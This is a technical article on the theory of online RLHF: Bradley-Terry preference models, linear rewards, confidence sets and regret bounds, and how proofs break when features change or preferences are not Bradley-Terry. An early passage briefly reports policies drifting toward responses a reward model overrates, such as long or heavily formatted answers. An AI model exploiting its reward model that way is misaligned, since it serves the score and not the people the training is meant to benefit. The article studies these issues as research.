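# Extending the theory of online RLHF beyond fixed features and Bradley-Terry preferences

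## What online RLHF theory assumes and what it promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but a person who reads two replies to the same question can usually pick the better one, and RLHF turns many such picks into a training signal. Researchers first applied the idea to deep learning models in 2017, and it is now a standard step in building chat assistants. In online RLHF, developers keep collecting comparisons during training, on responses written by the current version of the model. Theorists have worked out how many comparisons are needed to guarantee a model of a given quality. Most of their sharpest guarantees assume that the quality of a response is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and that people choose between responses according to a particular formula,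 the Bradley-Terry rule.

### The training loop

Training starts from a language model already tuned on prompts paired with good responses. In the usual pipeline, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes, this reference model is also the first policy. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so any language model is a policy. Theory papers call the prompt a context and the response an action or arm. These terms come from bandit problems, in which a gambler learns what each slot machine pays by playing it.

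*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes online RLHF as a loop. In round t, the learner takes a prompt x and two responses, a and a′. A person compares them and returns a label y, which is 1 if a is better and 0 if a′ is better. The learner adds this comparison to its dataset and refits a reward model r(x, a), which scores any response to any prompt. It may then update the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

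Offline RLHF runs through these steps once, on a dataset that developers collected beforehand. The reward model is trained only on the kinds of response in that dataset, but the policy drifts during training towards other kinds, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Training then tends to push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, such as long or heavily formatted answers that are no better. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses corrects the reward model on the kinds of response the policy now produces.

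### Bradley-Terry choices and linear rewards

To prove anything about this loop, a theorist has to say how labels arise. The standard answer, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward which nobody observes directly, and that the labeller's choice depends on it through

P(a beats a′) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, a′))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)),

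where σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) is the logistic function. If a has reward 1 and a′ has reward 0, the labeller prefers a with probability 0.731. Rewards of 6 and 5 give the same 0.731, since only the difference counts. The logistic function is the model's link function: it converts a reward difference into a choice probability, and other link functions would convert it differently. Practitioners rely on the rule as much as theorists do. According to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chapter in an online textbook, the Bradley-Terry reward model is the most common kind.

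The other standard assumption concerns the reward itself. Li and colleagues, like many before them, take it to be linear:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ*.

Here φ is the feature map, a function that turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, and θ* is a vector of d weights that the learner has to estimate. φ is assumed to be "known and fixed". *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption and suggests meeting it the same way, by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and using the remaining network's output as φ. The removed layer's weights then serve as θ*. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, d was 4,096.

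This is a strong claim about the world. It requires that some set of weights on those 4,096 numbers reproduces human preferences exactly, a condition known as realizability. It also requires that the numbers themselves stay put while the comparisons come in. In exchange, the learning problem becomes very simple. Write

z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)

for the feature difference of the two responses. The probability that a wins is then σ(z·θ*), so each comparison is a yes-or-no observation about the direction z, and whatever the two responses share cancels out. Estimating θ* is logistic regression. The learner looks for the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the sum over past rounds of a log-loss, −log σ(z·θ) when a won and −log(1 − σ(z·θ)) when it lost. If a candidate θ gives z·θ = 1, the loss is 0.31 when a wins and 1.31 when it loses. The total is convex in θ,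 so a standard optimiser can find the minimum, and the statistics of such estimates are well understood. A reward model whose inner layers also move has neither property in general.

### What the guarantees measure

One of the two main ways to score a learner is the sub-optimality gap of its final policy, which is the reward of the best response minus the reward of the policy's response. Li and colleagues average this gap over prompts. Das and colleagues instead take the gap on the worst prompt, and they give an example where the choice matters a great deal.

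Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two possible responses each, and the first response is always better by a reward of 6.9. The feature difference is z = (1, 0) on 999 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) on the last. The learner draws 50 prompts at random and asks for a label on each. With probability at least 0.9, it never draws the last prompt and every label favours the first response. The best-fitting weights then put everything on the first coordinate, because no comparison carried information about the second, and they rank the wrong response first on the last prompt. The gap on that prompt is 6.9, and Das and colleagues conclude that sampling prompts uniformly can leave a learner with a worst-prompt gap that does not shrink. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, however, the gap is only about 0.007. The example also needs a reward difference that grows with the number of prompts and a budget far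 smaller than that number. It shows that random sampling can miss rare but informative prompts, but it is weak evidence that random sampling does badly on the typical prompt.

Regret, the other measure, counts what happens along the way. If real users see both responses, a learner that shows them bad ones in order to learn is doing harm while it learns. Li and colleagues therefore add up, over all T rounds,

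r(x, best response) − ½ (r(x, a) + r(x, a′)).

If the best available response is worth 1.0 and the two shown are worth 0.8 and 0.4, the round adds 0.4 to the regret, the gap between 1.0 and the average of the two. Earlier work counted only one of the responses toward the regret, so the learner could show one good answer and use the other slot for random experiments. With the average, both responses have to be good to keep the regret low. The usual target is regret that grows like √T, since the average regret per round then shrinks like 1/√T.

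Many papers, and most practical systems, add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The learner then maximises

E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the average, under π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree. The inverse KL weight η sets how loose the leash is, a larger η meaning a weaker penalty. This objective has an exact solution,

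π*(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(η r(x, a)),

so the optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential in the reward, and rescales them to sum to one. Say the reference model gives a response of reward 1 on 10% of occasions and one of reward 0 on the other 90%. At η = 1 the optimal policy gives the better response 23% of the time, and at η = 5 it does so 94% of the time. A response that the reference model never produces stays at zero however good it is. The exponential cuts both ways: at η = 5, overrating a response by a single unit of reward multiplies its odds by about 148. In papers that use the penalty, gap and regret compare penalised values, and the benchmark is π* and not the single best response. Bounds on the penalised and unpenalised versions are thus promises about different things.

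### The size of the promises, and κ

The strongest possible guarantee depends on who controls the data. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of three arrangements. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors, and T is the number of comparisons.

| Setting | Who picks the prompt | Who picks the responses | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive collection | environment | environment | gap of √d × a coverage term |
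| Active collection | learner | learner | gap of d√(κ/T) |
| Deployment | users | learner | regret of d√(κT) |

In the passive case, the coverage term is large when the collected comparisons provide little information about the responses the best policy would give. The learner cannot fix this because it does not choose the data. In active collection, the learner queries the pair it is least certain about, and the coverage term disappears from the bound. In deployment, the learner shows the response with the highest estimated reward alongside a second response, chosen for a combination of high estimated reward and uncertainty relative to the first. All three results rely on a confidence region around the estimate of θ*, and the proof uses both assumptions to construct that region.

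The quantity κ, the non-linearity coefficient, is the largest value of one over the slope of the link function across all the reward differences that could occur. For the logistic function, one over the slope at a difference w equals 2 + exp(w) + exp(−w). At w = 0 this is 4. If rewards lie within ±1, differences reach 2 and κ is about 9.5. If they lie within ±5, differences reach 10 and κ is about 22,000. Within ±10 it is about 485 million. (Some papers use κ for the reciprocal, so their bounds need converting before anyone compares them with these.)

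The explosion happens because lopsided comparisons carry almost no information. When two responses differ by 10 in reward, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A learner who sees the better response win 100 times in a row cannot tell whether the difference is 10 or 7. In older analyses, regret grew with κ itself. Li and colleagues reduce this to √κ, which for rewards within ±5 replaces a factor of 22,000 with about 148, but √κ is still exponential in the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes exponential scaling to every earlier online RLHF algorithm and identifies questions with objectively correct answers as a case where it is harmful. It presents an algorithm whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with the range.

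The theory explains which factors determine how much data learning requires and gives a way to rank algorithms by that amount, but its bounds are not forecasts. With d = 4,096 and κ = 22,000, and ignoring hidden constants, d√(κ/T) does not fall below 10, the largest possible gap when rewards lie within ±5, until T reaches roughly 3.7 billion comparisons. Li and colleagues trained their reward models on 30,000 comparisons in one experiment and 6,400 in another.

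The experiments support only part of this. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to make training faster, so their method updates the reward model from the newest comparison alone, while the standard approach refits on the whole history every round. With 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 1,489 seconds, against 4,982 for the standard fit, at similar accuracy. The benefit of choosing comparisons actively was less clear. With the fast update, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.97% under random choice to 70.43% on the Llama model, but only from 66.80% to 67.11% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a difference smaller than the reported spread of 0.5 points. Their practical version also replaces the uncertainty calculation with a simpler procedure that the theorem does not cover. It samples several responses, scores them all, and compares the highest-scoring with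 the lowest-scoring.

### Two open questions

Li and colleagues close their paper with two limits of their analysis. They assume a fixed feature map, though "in practice, this mapping may evolve throughout the training process", and they leave the effect of changing features to future work. They also assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and propose "extending the framework to other preference models", such as Plackett-Luce, which models rankings of longer lists of responses.

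The fixed-feature and Bradley-Terry assumptions can both fail in practice. Developers commonly update all of a reward model's layers rather than only the last, so the φ that produced the feature differences in early rounds differs from the φ in later ones. There may then be no fixed θ* that explains every label in the learner's current coordinates. Plackett-Luce is only a mild departure from Bradley-Terry, since the two are identical for a pair of responses, but real preferences may depart much further. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* slides on preference data list preferences that drift during labelling, change with framing and sometimes form cycles. No single reward function can represent a cycle under any link function that favours the higher reward.

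Work on changing features either keeps the linear analysis and adds a penalty for every shift in φ, or replaces the linear reward with a trained network or a general class of functions. Work on the choice rule replaces the logistic link with another, drops the reward and learns pairwise preferences directly, or models disagreement between annotators. Most results relax one assumption and keep the other. A paper with a neural reward typically keeps Bradley-Terry labels, and a paper without rewards often fixes its class of preference functions in advance. Das and colleagues partly relax both assumptions in an appendix, which extends their setup to reward classes of bounded complexity and their algorithm to preference models other than Bradley-Terry. However, they still fix the class before the first comparison, so these extensions don't cover features that change as labels arrive.

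## How the standard proof works and where it needs each assumption

Li and colleagues prove their bounds with an argument developed for linear bandits, where each arm's reward is a linear function of its features plus noise. The learner tracks its uncertainty about every possible comparison. The regret in each round is at most a constant times the uncertainty of the pair shown, and these uncertainties add up to only about √T over T rounds. Saha (2021) extended this argument to comparisons in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, and Li and colleagues refined it.

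### From comparisons to a confidence set

The weights θ̂ that minimise the log-loss on past comparisons satisfy

Σ (y_i − σ(z_i·θ̂)) z_i = 0.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, label y_i equals σ(z_i·θ*) plus a noise term ε_i that averages zero. Substituting this gives

Σ [σ(z_i·θ̂) − σ(z_i·θ*)] z_i = Σ ε_i z_i.

The left side grows with the distance between θ̂ and θ*, and the right side is the accumulated noise. How much the noise can distort the estimate depends on how much information the comparisons carried, which theorists record in a matrix:

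V = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and z zᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is z_j z_k. The regulariser λ, a positive number, makes V invertible before the comparisons have covered every direction. (Saha leaves it out and opens with random comparisons until every direction has some coverage, which is one reason that analysis needs the sets of responses to arrive as independent draws from a single distribution.) The uncertainty of a pair with feature difference z is then

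u(z) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

With two-dimensional features, λ = 1, and 100 comparisons along (1, 0), V is diag(101, 1). Another pair along (1, 0) has uncertainty 1/√101, or about 0.10, while a pair along (0, 1) has uncertainty 1, the same as before any data was collected.

The confidence set contains every θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂)) is at most some radius β. It is an ellipse, narrow in the directions that past comparisons covered. In the example, with β = 1, it reaches 0.10 either side of θ̂ along the first axis and 1 along the second. If θ* lies inside the set, then for every pair

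|z·θ̂ − z·θ*| ≤ β u(z),

so the estimated reward difference is wrong by at most β times the pair's uncertainty. The rest of the proof uses the labels only through this inequality.

Choosing β takes some care, because the learner picks its queries by looking at earlier labels. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and textbook confidence intervals do not apply. The standard remedy is a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved in 2011, which *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) restates. It has two conditions. Each noise term must have mean zero given the past and a spread of at most R, and each vector z_i must be fixed before the noise in label i arrives. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and at every round simultaneously,

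(Σ ε_i z_i)ᵀ V⁻¹ (Σ ε_i z_i) ≤ 2R² log(√(det V / det λI) / δ).

For yes-or-no labels R is 1/2. The determinant of V grows no faster than about t^d, so its logarithm grows like d log t, and the accumulated noise, measured this way, is of order √d up to logarithms. Turning noise in the labels into error in θ̂ costs a further factor of up to κ, because the slope of the logistic curve can be as small as 1/κ. Saha's radius, rewritten with κ as the largest inverse slope, is

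β = (κ/2) √((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)),

or roughly κ√d.

### Choosing the pair

Saha points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret proportional to T if it chooses among pairs of responses and treats the probability that one response beats the other as the payoff. It settles on the most lopsided pair, the best response against the worst. With three responses worth 1, 0.8 and 0, it would keep showing the ones worth 1 and 0 and incur a regret of 0.5 in every round. A learner with low regret has to end up comparing the best response with itself or with one nearly as good.

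In each round, Saha's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, therefore keeps a promising set of responses that could still be the best according to the confidence set. Response a stays if its estimated lead over b plus β u(a, b) is positive for every rival b, where u(a, b) is the uncertainty of the pair. The learner then shows the most uncertain pair in the promising set.

Suppose V is diag(101, 1), β is 1, the estimated weights are (1, 0), and there are three responses with features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (0.8, 0.6). B trails A by an estimated 1 with a margin of error of 0.10, so the learner drops B. C trails A by an estimated 0.2, and the margin of error is 0.60 because A and C differ mostly in the second feature, which no past comparison covered. The learner therefore keeps C and compares it with A.

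The regret bound follows in a few lines. As long as θ* is in the confidence set, the best response a* always survives, since its true lead over any rival is never negative and its estimated lead is off by at most the margin. Let r̂ be the estimated reward and let a be either of the two responses on show. Then

r(a*) − r(a) ≤ r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + β u(a*, a) ≤ 2β u(a*, a) ≤ 2β u_t,

where u_t is the uncertainty of the pair the learner shows in round t. The first inequality is the confidence set. The next holds because a survived its comparison with a*, so a* cannot lead it by more than β u(a*, a). The last holds because a* and a were both in the promising set and the learner showed the most uncertain pair there. Both responses are therefore within 2β u_t of the best, and so is their average.

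The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper uses the same argument. The selection rule in their main text shows the response a with the highest estimated reward alongside the response b that maximises r̂(b) + β u(a, b). This rule gives a similar result without a promising set. The shortfall of a is at most r̂(b) − r̂(a) + β u(a, b), which is at most β u(a, b) because a has the highest estimated reward. Adding the largest possible gap between a and b shows that b is within 2β u(a, b) of the best response. The regret for the round is therefore at most 1.5 β u(a, b).

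The proof is even shorter when the learner also chooses the prompt and regret during learning doesn't count. In each round, the learner queries the most uncertain pair over all prompts, and its final policy maximises the average of all its past reward estimates. For any prompt, the learner could have queried the best response against the final policy's response in every round, so the uncertainty of that pair in round t was at most u_t. The gap on that prompt is then at most (β/T) Σ u_t. Li and colleagues state the result for the average prompt, but this step holds for each prompt separately, so their proof also covers the worst-prompt gap that Das and colleagues study.

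### Adding up the uncertainty

Everything now depends on the sum of the u_t. The elliptical potential lemma bounds it, and *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) calls it a key component in the analysis of the main linear bandit algorithms. The lemma tracks the determinant of V, which can be thought of as the total volume of information so far. Adding a comparison changes it in a very convenient way:

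det(V + z zᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + u(z)²).

A comparison thus multiplies the determinant by an amount that depends only on its own uncertainty beforehand. In the example above, comparing A with C multiplies it by 1.36 and lowers the uncertainty of that same pair from 0.60 to 0.51. The determinant also has a ceiling. If every z has length at most Z, then after T rounds det V is at most (λ + TZ²/d)^d. The logarithms of all the factors 1 + u_t² therefore sum to no more than d log(1 + TZ²/(λd)). As long as u_t is at most 1, which a large enough λ ensures, u_t² is at most 2 log(1 + u_t²), and so

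Σ u_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + TZ²/(λd)).

In one dimension, with λ = 1 and every z equal to 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 100 rounds they sum to 5.19, below the bound of 9.23. A sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total uncertainty is at most √(2dT log(1 + TZ²/(λd))), which is √(dT) up to logarithmic factors.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that even in one dimension, some sequences of comparisons make the total uncertainty grow on the order of √(T log T), so no proof of this type can remove the logarithm entirely. An algorithm with a better bound may still exist. The dependence on the starting matrix is a practical weakness, because if λ is close to zero, u_t can be far above 1 and the step from u_t² to its logarithm fails. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian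 Bandit* (2026), which studies bandits with direct numerical rewards, proves a version of the lemma that keeps track of the starting matrix and allows it to be nearly zero.

Multiplying Saha's radius of κ√d by a total uncertainty of √(dT) gives a regret bound of dκ√T. Saha states the bound as d√T because the paper limits rewards to a narrow range, where κ is at most about 57 and is treated as a constant. Saha also proves that no algorithm can do better than √(dT) in general, and gives a more complex algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, including a logarithm of the number of responses. That algorithm sorts comparisons into groups within which the labels are independent, which removes a factor of √d from the radius.

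Li and colleagues save on κ instead. V gives every comparison the same weight, although a lopsided comparison carries much less information than an even one. They replace it with

H = λI + Σ σ′(z_i·θ̃_{i+1}) z_i z_iᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and θ̃_{i+1} is the estimate just after comparison i. Measured in this matrix, the radius is about √d, with no factor exponential in the reward range. The potential lemma still works with V, however, and since H is at least V/κ, moving from one to the other multiplies each uncertainty by up to √κ. The product is d√(κT). When Li and colleagues computed κ during their own training runs they found 172, with a spread of 85, so the saving there is a factor of about 13. Converting every comparison at the worst-case rate is wasteful, because a good learner soon shows mostly pairs of similar quality, and more refined analyses of logistic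 bandits use this to keep κ out of the leading term.

### Updating without the past data

At round t, refitting θ̂ to the whole history takes time of order t log t and storage of order t. Li and colleagues replace the refit with online mirror descent, a family of methods that take a step against the newest loss and charge for the distance moved. Let α be the step size. For the newest comparison, with label y and feature difference z, the update computes

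g = (σ(z·θ̃_t) − y) z,

H̃ = H_t + α σ′(z·θ̃_t) z zᵀ,

θ̃_{t+1} = θ̃_t − α H̃⁻¹ g.

If the updated weights fall outside the permitted range, the learner moves them to the nearest permitted point. It then adds σ′(z·θ̃_{t+1}) z zᵀ to H and discards the comparison. The distance penalty is measured in the norm defined by H, called the "local norm", so it is small for moves in directions with little past data and large in directions with a lot.

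Suppose the current estimate is zero, α is 1, and H is diag(26, 1), as it would be after 100 even comparisons along (1, 0). If the labeller prefers the first response of a new pair along (1, 0), the estimate's first coordinate increases by 0.019. The same label on a pair along (0, 1) increases the second coordinate by 0.4. Refitting to the full history would also change the estimate much less in the first case, but this update uses the history only through H and θ̃.

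Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* stay within a radius of order √d (log(t/δ))² of θ̃_t at every round. The proof compares the total loss of the successive estimates with that of θ*. This comparison is not routine because θ̃_{t+1} is scored on label t, which was already used to compute it. The proof therefore introduces an intermediate forecaster, which averages predictions over a distribution of weights centred on θ̃_t and so is fixed before label t arrives. It then uses probability theory to compare θ* with the forecaster, and algebra to compare the forecaster with θ̃_{t+1}.

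With d = 4,096, H has about 17 million entries, which is manageable for a last layer, but an H covering all the weights of a language model would be far too large. The experiments therefore never build H. They approximate H̃⁻¹g with three steps of an iterative solver applied to the curvature of the current loss, and a damping term that changes during training replaces the accumulated history. The reported gains in speed are real, but they do not test how well a stored H tracks uncertainty.

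### Where the proof uses fixed features

Both assumptions enter at almost every step.

| Step | Use of fixed features | Use of Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate θ | one θ* accounts for the labels of every round | each label has mean σ(z·θ*) |
| Confidence set | each z is fixed before its label arrives, and all of them share one coordinate system | the slope lies between 1/κ and 1/4 |
| Promising set | current responses are in the same coordinates as V | a best response exists |
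| Regret of a round | estimates and uncertainties refer to the same z | regret is a difference of the rewards that drive the labels |
| Potential lemma | V grows by the same z whose uncertainty the learner counted | none |
| One-pass update | discarded comparisons never need new features | the log-loss has a good quadratic approximation |

The two-dimensional example shows how the matrix fails when features change. After 100 comparisons along (1, 0), V is diag(101, 1). Suppose a training update then rotates the features by 90 degrees, moving (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A new pair along (1, 0) now differs in a way that no labeller has judged, so its true uncertainty is 1, but the stored matrix still gives 0.10, which is ten times too low. The learner will therefore discard responses that could be the best and will not query the pairs that would correct the mistake. Along (0, 1)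 the stored uncertainty is too high, so the learner wastes comparisons on a direction that already has 100 labels.

If training rotates the last layer's weights along with the features, every predicted reward stays the same, so accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal that the error margins are wrong. If the weights stay fixed while the features rotate, the predictions are wrong too, and the learner gives them the same narrow margins.

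For a change of this kind there is an exact repair. Suppose that every feature vector φ becomes Aφ for a known invertible matrix A. Each past z becomes Az, so its contribution z zᵀ becomes A z zᵀ Aᵀ, and the whole matrix becomes

V′ = A V Aᵀ.

The change leaves the uncertainty of any pair the same, because (Az)ᵀ (A V Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Az) = zᵀ V⁻¹ z. The true weights become (Aᵀ)⁻¹ θ*, which give the same rewards, and the learner multiplies its estimate by the same matrix. In the example, V′ is diag(1, 101), and the pair along (1, 0) gets its correct uncertainty of 1. The learner needs no past comparisons to make these updates, so the one-pass method still works after a known linear change.

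A non-linear change is different, because two histories with the same V can require different repairs. Suppose there is a single feature and an update replaces φ with φ². Comparing responses with features 1 and 0 gives z = 1 both before and after the update. Comparing responses with features 3 and 2 gives z = 1 before and z = 9 − 4 = 5 after. With λ = 1, 100 comparisons of either kind give V = 101 before the update. Under the new features, the correct V is 101 for the first kind and 2,501 for the second, so the uncertainty of a new pair with z = 1 is 0.10 or 0.02, respectively. The correct V can't be computed from the stored one. It requires the original prompts and responses, which the one-pass method has discarded.

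Recomputing V from the stored comparisons after every update makes the matrix correct but does not restore the potential lemma. The lemma relies on information only accumulating, so that the determinant of V starts at a known value, never falls and is bounded above. A training update can make the determinant fall. Suppose that after each update, all past comparisons lie along (1, 0) in the new coordinates and the next query lies along (0, 1). Each query then has uncertainty 1, so the total over 100 rounds is 100, whereas with fixed two-dimensional features of length 1 it could not exceed 40. The regret bound then grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing, although the actual regret may be much lower. This case is extreme, but it shows that a proof for changing features has to limit how much information an update can lose, or replace the potential lemma with a count that does not depend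 on coordinates, such as the eluder dimension.

### Features trained on past labels

The confidence set can fail even if the learner re-encodes all its past data after each update and the new features happen to satisfy realizability. The 2011 theorem requires each z_i to be fixed before the noise ε_i in label i arrives. Queries that depend on earlier labels meet this condition, because the learner picks pair i before seeing label i. But training the features on label i makes z_i partly a function of ε_i, so the sum of ε_i z_i no longer averages to zero.

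Suppose 100 comparisons are between equally good responses, so that each label is a coin flip and every ε_i is +1/2 or −1/2. Use one feature, with each z_i equal to +1 or −1, and λ = 1. If we fix the signs of the z_i before seeing the labels, the noise term √((Σ ε_i z_i)² / V) is typically about 0.5, and the theorem keeps it below 1.63 with probability 95%. Now suppose the signs come from a network trained on the labels. If the network is flexible enough to match every z_i to the sign of its ε_i, the sum is 50 and the noise term is 4.98. The bound then fails every time, and the learned feature seems to predict human preferences perfectly even though the labels are random. Real training is less extreme, but a network that can memorise its training labels could come close.

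The proof can instead use a bound that holds for all candidate feature maps at once, including whichever one training produces. For any single map chosen in advance, the z_i meet the theorem's condition. With N candidates, the learner applies the theorem to each at an error probability of δ/N, so the chance that any of the N bounds fails is at most δ. This adds log N inside the bound. In the coin-flip example, 1,000 candidates raise the limit from 1.63 to 2.47. Allowing all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of signs raises it to 6.11, which covers the value of 4.98, but only because a bound that large excludes nothing. For a neural network N is infinite, and the usual approach is to cover the class of networks with a finite grid and count the grid points. The logarithm of that count generally grows with the number of trainable weights, so a naive count gives a vacuous bound for a language model with billions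 of weights and a few thousand comparisons.

Building V from each z as it stood at the moment of the query satisfies the theorem's condition, because the network that produced each vector had been trained only on earlier labels. But these vectors come from many different coordinate systems, and no single θ* fits them all. A learner with changing features therefore has to choose between them and re-encoded vectors, which share coordinates but depend on the noise.

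A more conservative option is to freeze φ, collect fresh labels, and estimate θ from those labels alone. Both conditions then hold within each stretch of training, provided every frozen map satisfies realizability, but V resets to λI each time φ changes. If the features change k times at even intervals, each stretch of T/k rounds contributes regret of order d√(κT/k), for a total of order d√(κkT). A hundred changes multiply the bound by 10, and a change in every round makes it linear in T.

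Training the features on the preference labels would undermine the proof for Saha's √(dT) algorithm more than the proof for the basic one. The Saha algorithm's smaller confidence radius requires the labels within a group to be independent given the features, and training the features on those labels breaks that independence.

### Where the proof uses Bradley-Terry

The proof uses Bradley-Terry from its first equation, where the noise averages to zero because each label has mean σ(z·θ*). If the true mean is different, the difference is a bias that more data does not remove. For example, if people choose by Bradley-Terry nine times in ten and at random otherwise, a true reward difference of 1 produces a win rate of 70.8%, from which a learner that assumes Bradley-Terry infers a difference of 0.89. A true difference of 3 becomes 2.28. The learner could absorb a constant factor by shrinking θ,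 but here the large difference shrinks by more than the small one, so a linear reward that was exactly right no longer fits the labels. The confidence set then concentrates around the wrong weights, and its stated error probability is no longer valid.

The proof also needs the slope of the logistic curve to stay above some positive number, so that κ is finite, and to change gradually, so that the slope at the estimate is close to the slope at the truth. For the logistic function, shifting a reward difference by 1 changes the slope by at most a factor of e. Li and colleagues use this property to show that a quadratic approximation to the newest loss is good enough, and the constants in that part of their proof grow polynomially, not exponentially, with the reward range. Another smooth, increasing link would also work, with different constants, if the learner knows it. Saha's estimate of θ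 already relies on general results for models of this kind.

Saha had already addressed part of the Plackett-Luce extension that Li and colleagues leave open. In the general version of Saha's setting, the labeller sees q responses and picks a winner by the Plackett-Luce rule, with linear rewards and fixed features. The best possible regret is of order √(dT) for every q, so under this model showing people more responses does not speed up learning beyond constant and logarithmic factors. The result covers only the choice of a single winner from sets of responses drawn at random, and it does not use the one-pass update.

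The last use of Bradley-Terry is the easiest to overlook, because it looks like part of the definition of regret. A round's regret is r(a*) − r(a), and labels give information about such reward differences, so the error in θ̂ translates directly into regret. Regret in reward also tracks regret in win probability. With rewards bounded by 1, Saha shows that if total regret in reward is R, the total shortfall in win probability against the best response is between R/(4e) and R/2. Without an underlying reward, this link is lost and a* may not exist. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, every response loses to another, so the promising set has no best response to keep. Regret then has to be measured against something else, as in Lee, Hong and colleagues' *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), which allows such cycles.

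## Keep the features fixed and count their change as error

The simplest way to save the standard proof is to freeze φ before the first comparison. V then stays accurate, the potential lemma holds, and the features cannot depend on noise in the labels. What suffers is realizability, because a network that went on training might come to represent parts of the true reward that the frozen one misses. The analysis counts those parts as error. For two responses to the same prompt, write

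r(x, a) − r(x, a′) = z·θ* + e,

where θ* is now the best set of weights for the frozen features and e is whatever they miss. If |e| never exceeds ε, the model is misspecified by ε.

### Why a frozen network might be enough

φ can stay fixed during online RLHF. The policy changes during training, but the feature map belongs to the reward model, which a developer can run on a separate copy of the network. That copy has already been trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has about 64,000 prompts, which is a lot of data for fitting 4,096 weights but very little for adjusting the eight billion in Llama-3-8B. If the last layer already encodes whether an answer is correct, polite and on topic, a weighted sum of its outputs may come close to what people prefer.

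Comparisons also cancel some errors that would affect numerical ratings, because only errors that differ between the two responses add to e. For example, if the frozen features make every answer to a legal question look half a point better than it is, the half point cancels when a labeller compares two answers to that question.

### What the one-pass experiment tests

Li and colleagues come closest to testing this view. Their experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, in batches of 8. The table gives the full results, averaged over five runs.

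| Update | Choice of comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on all data | random | 69.51% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Refit on all data | active | 69.82% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
| One-pass | random | 68.97% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| One-pass | active | 70.43% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gave the same accuracies and times. The June 2025 revision added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a second dataset, Mixture2, which combines several preference collections.

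The one-pass learner's lead over the refitted one is 0.61 points, which is probably real but small. Active choice helped the refitted learner by only 0.31 points, well within the spread, and the theory does not explain why it should help the one-pass learner nearly five times as much. In a separate run with randomly drawn comparisons, Li and colleagues switched both methods to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients. The one-pass method stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin, and they suggest this is because Adam already captures some of the curvature information that their update supplies.

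It matters a great deal whether the network below the last layer was also training, but Li and colleagues' description leaves this unclear. They call Llama-3-8B-Instruct the "foundation model" of the reward model and extract φ from its last layer, which suggests a frozen network with a trainable head. But they also reject updates whose computation grows with d² as too demanding for large models, which suggests that more than the last layer trains, since H would otherwise be a manageable size.

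The training times raise the same doubt. A frozen network has to process each response only once, because the learner can store the resulting vector. Refitting 4,096 weights to 6,400 stored vectors takes seconds, so most of the 58 minutes that the one-pass update saved would disappear. Memory would hardly be a concern either, since the stored vectors have only about 1.6 times as many entries as H. Li and colleagues attribute their speed to not having to recompute old comparisons, but recomputation is necessary only if the network has changed. So either the network was frozen and a better baseline would have been nearly as fast, or it was being trained and the theorem does not cover the experiment.

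The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about ε. With 6,400 comparisons and 4,096 weights, a linear head can almost certainly fit even random labels, because this becomes unlikely only when there are more than about twice as many comparisons as weights. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the reward is linear. The passive experiment has 30,000 comparisons, enough to rule out a perfect fit by chance, and there the one-pass method reached a higher held-out accuracy than the refitted baseline. But nobody knows what accuracy the best possible reward model would reach on these labels, so the 30% of errors could come from the features, from noise or from too little data.

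The labels come from GPT-4's scores, not from human choices or the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4 scored four model-written answers to each prompt, and the binarized dataset pairs the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, picked at random. The learner chose from these existing comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the features work on responses from a policy that keeps changing.

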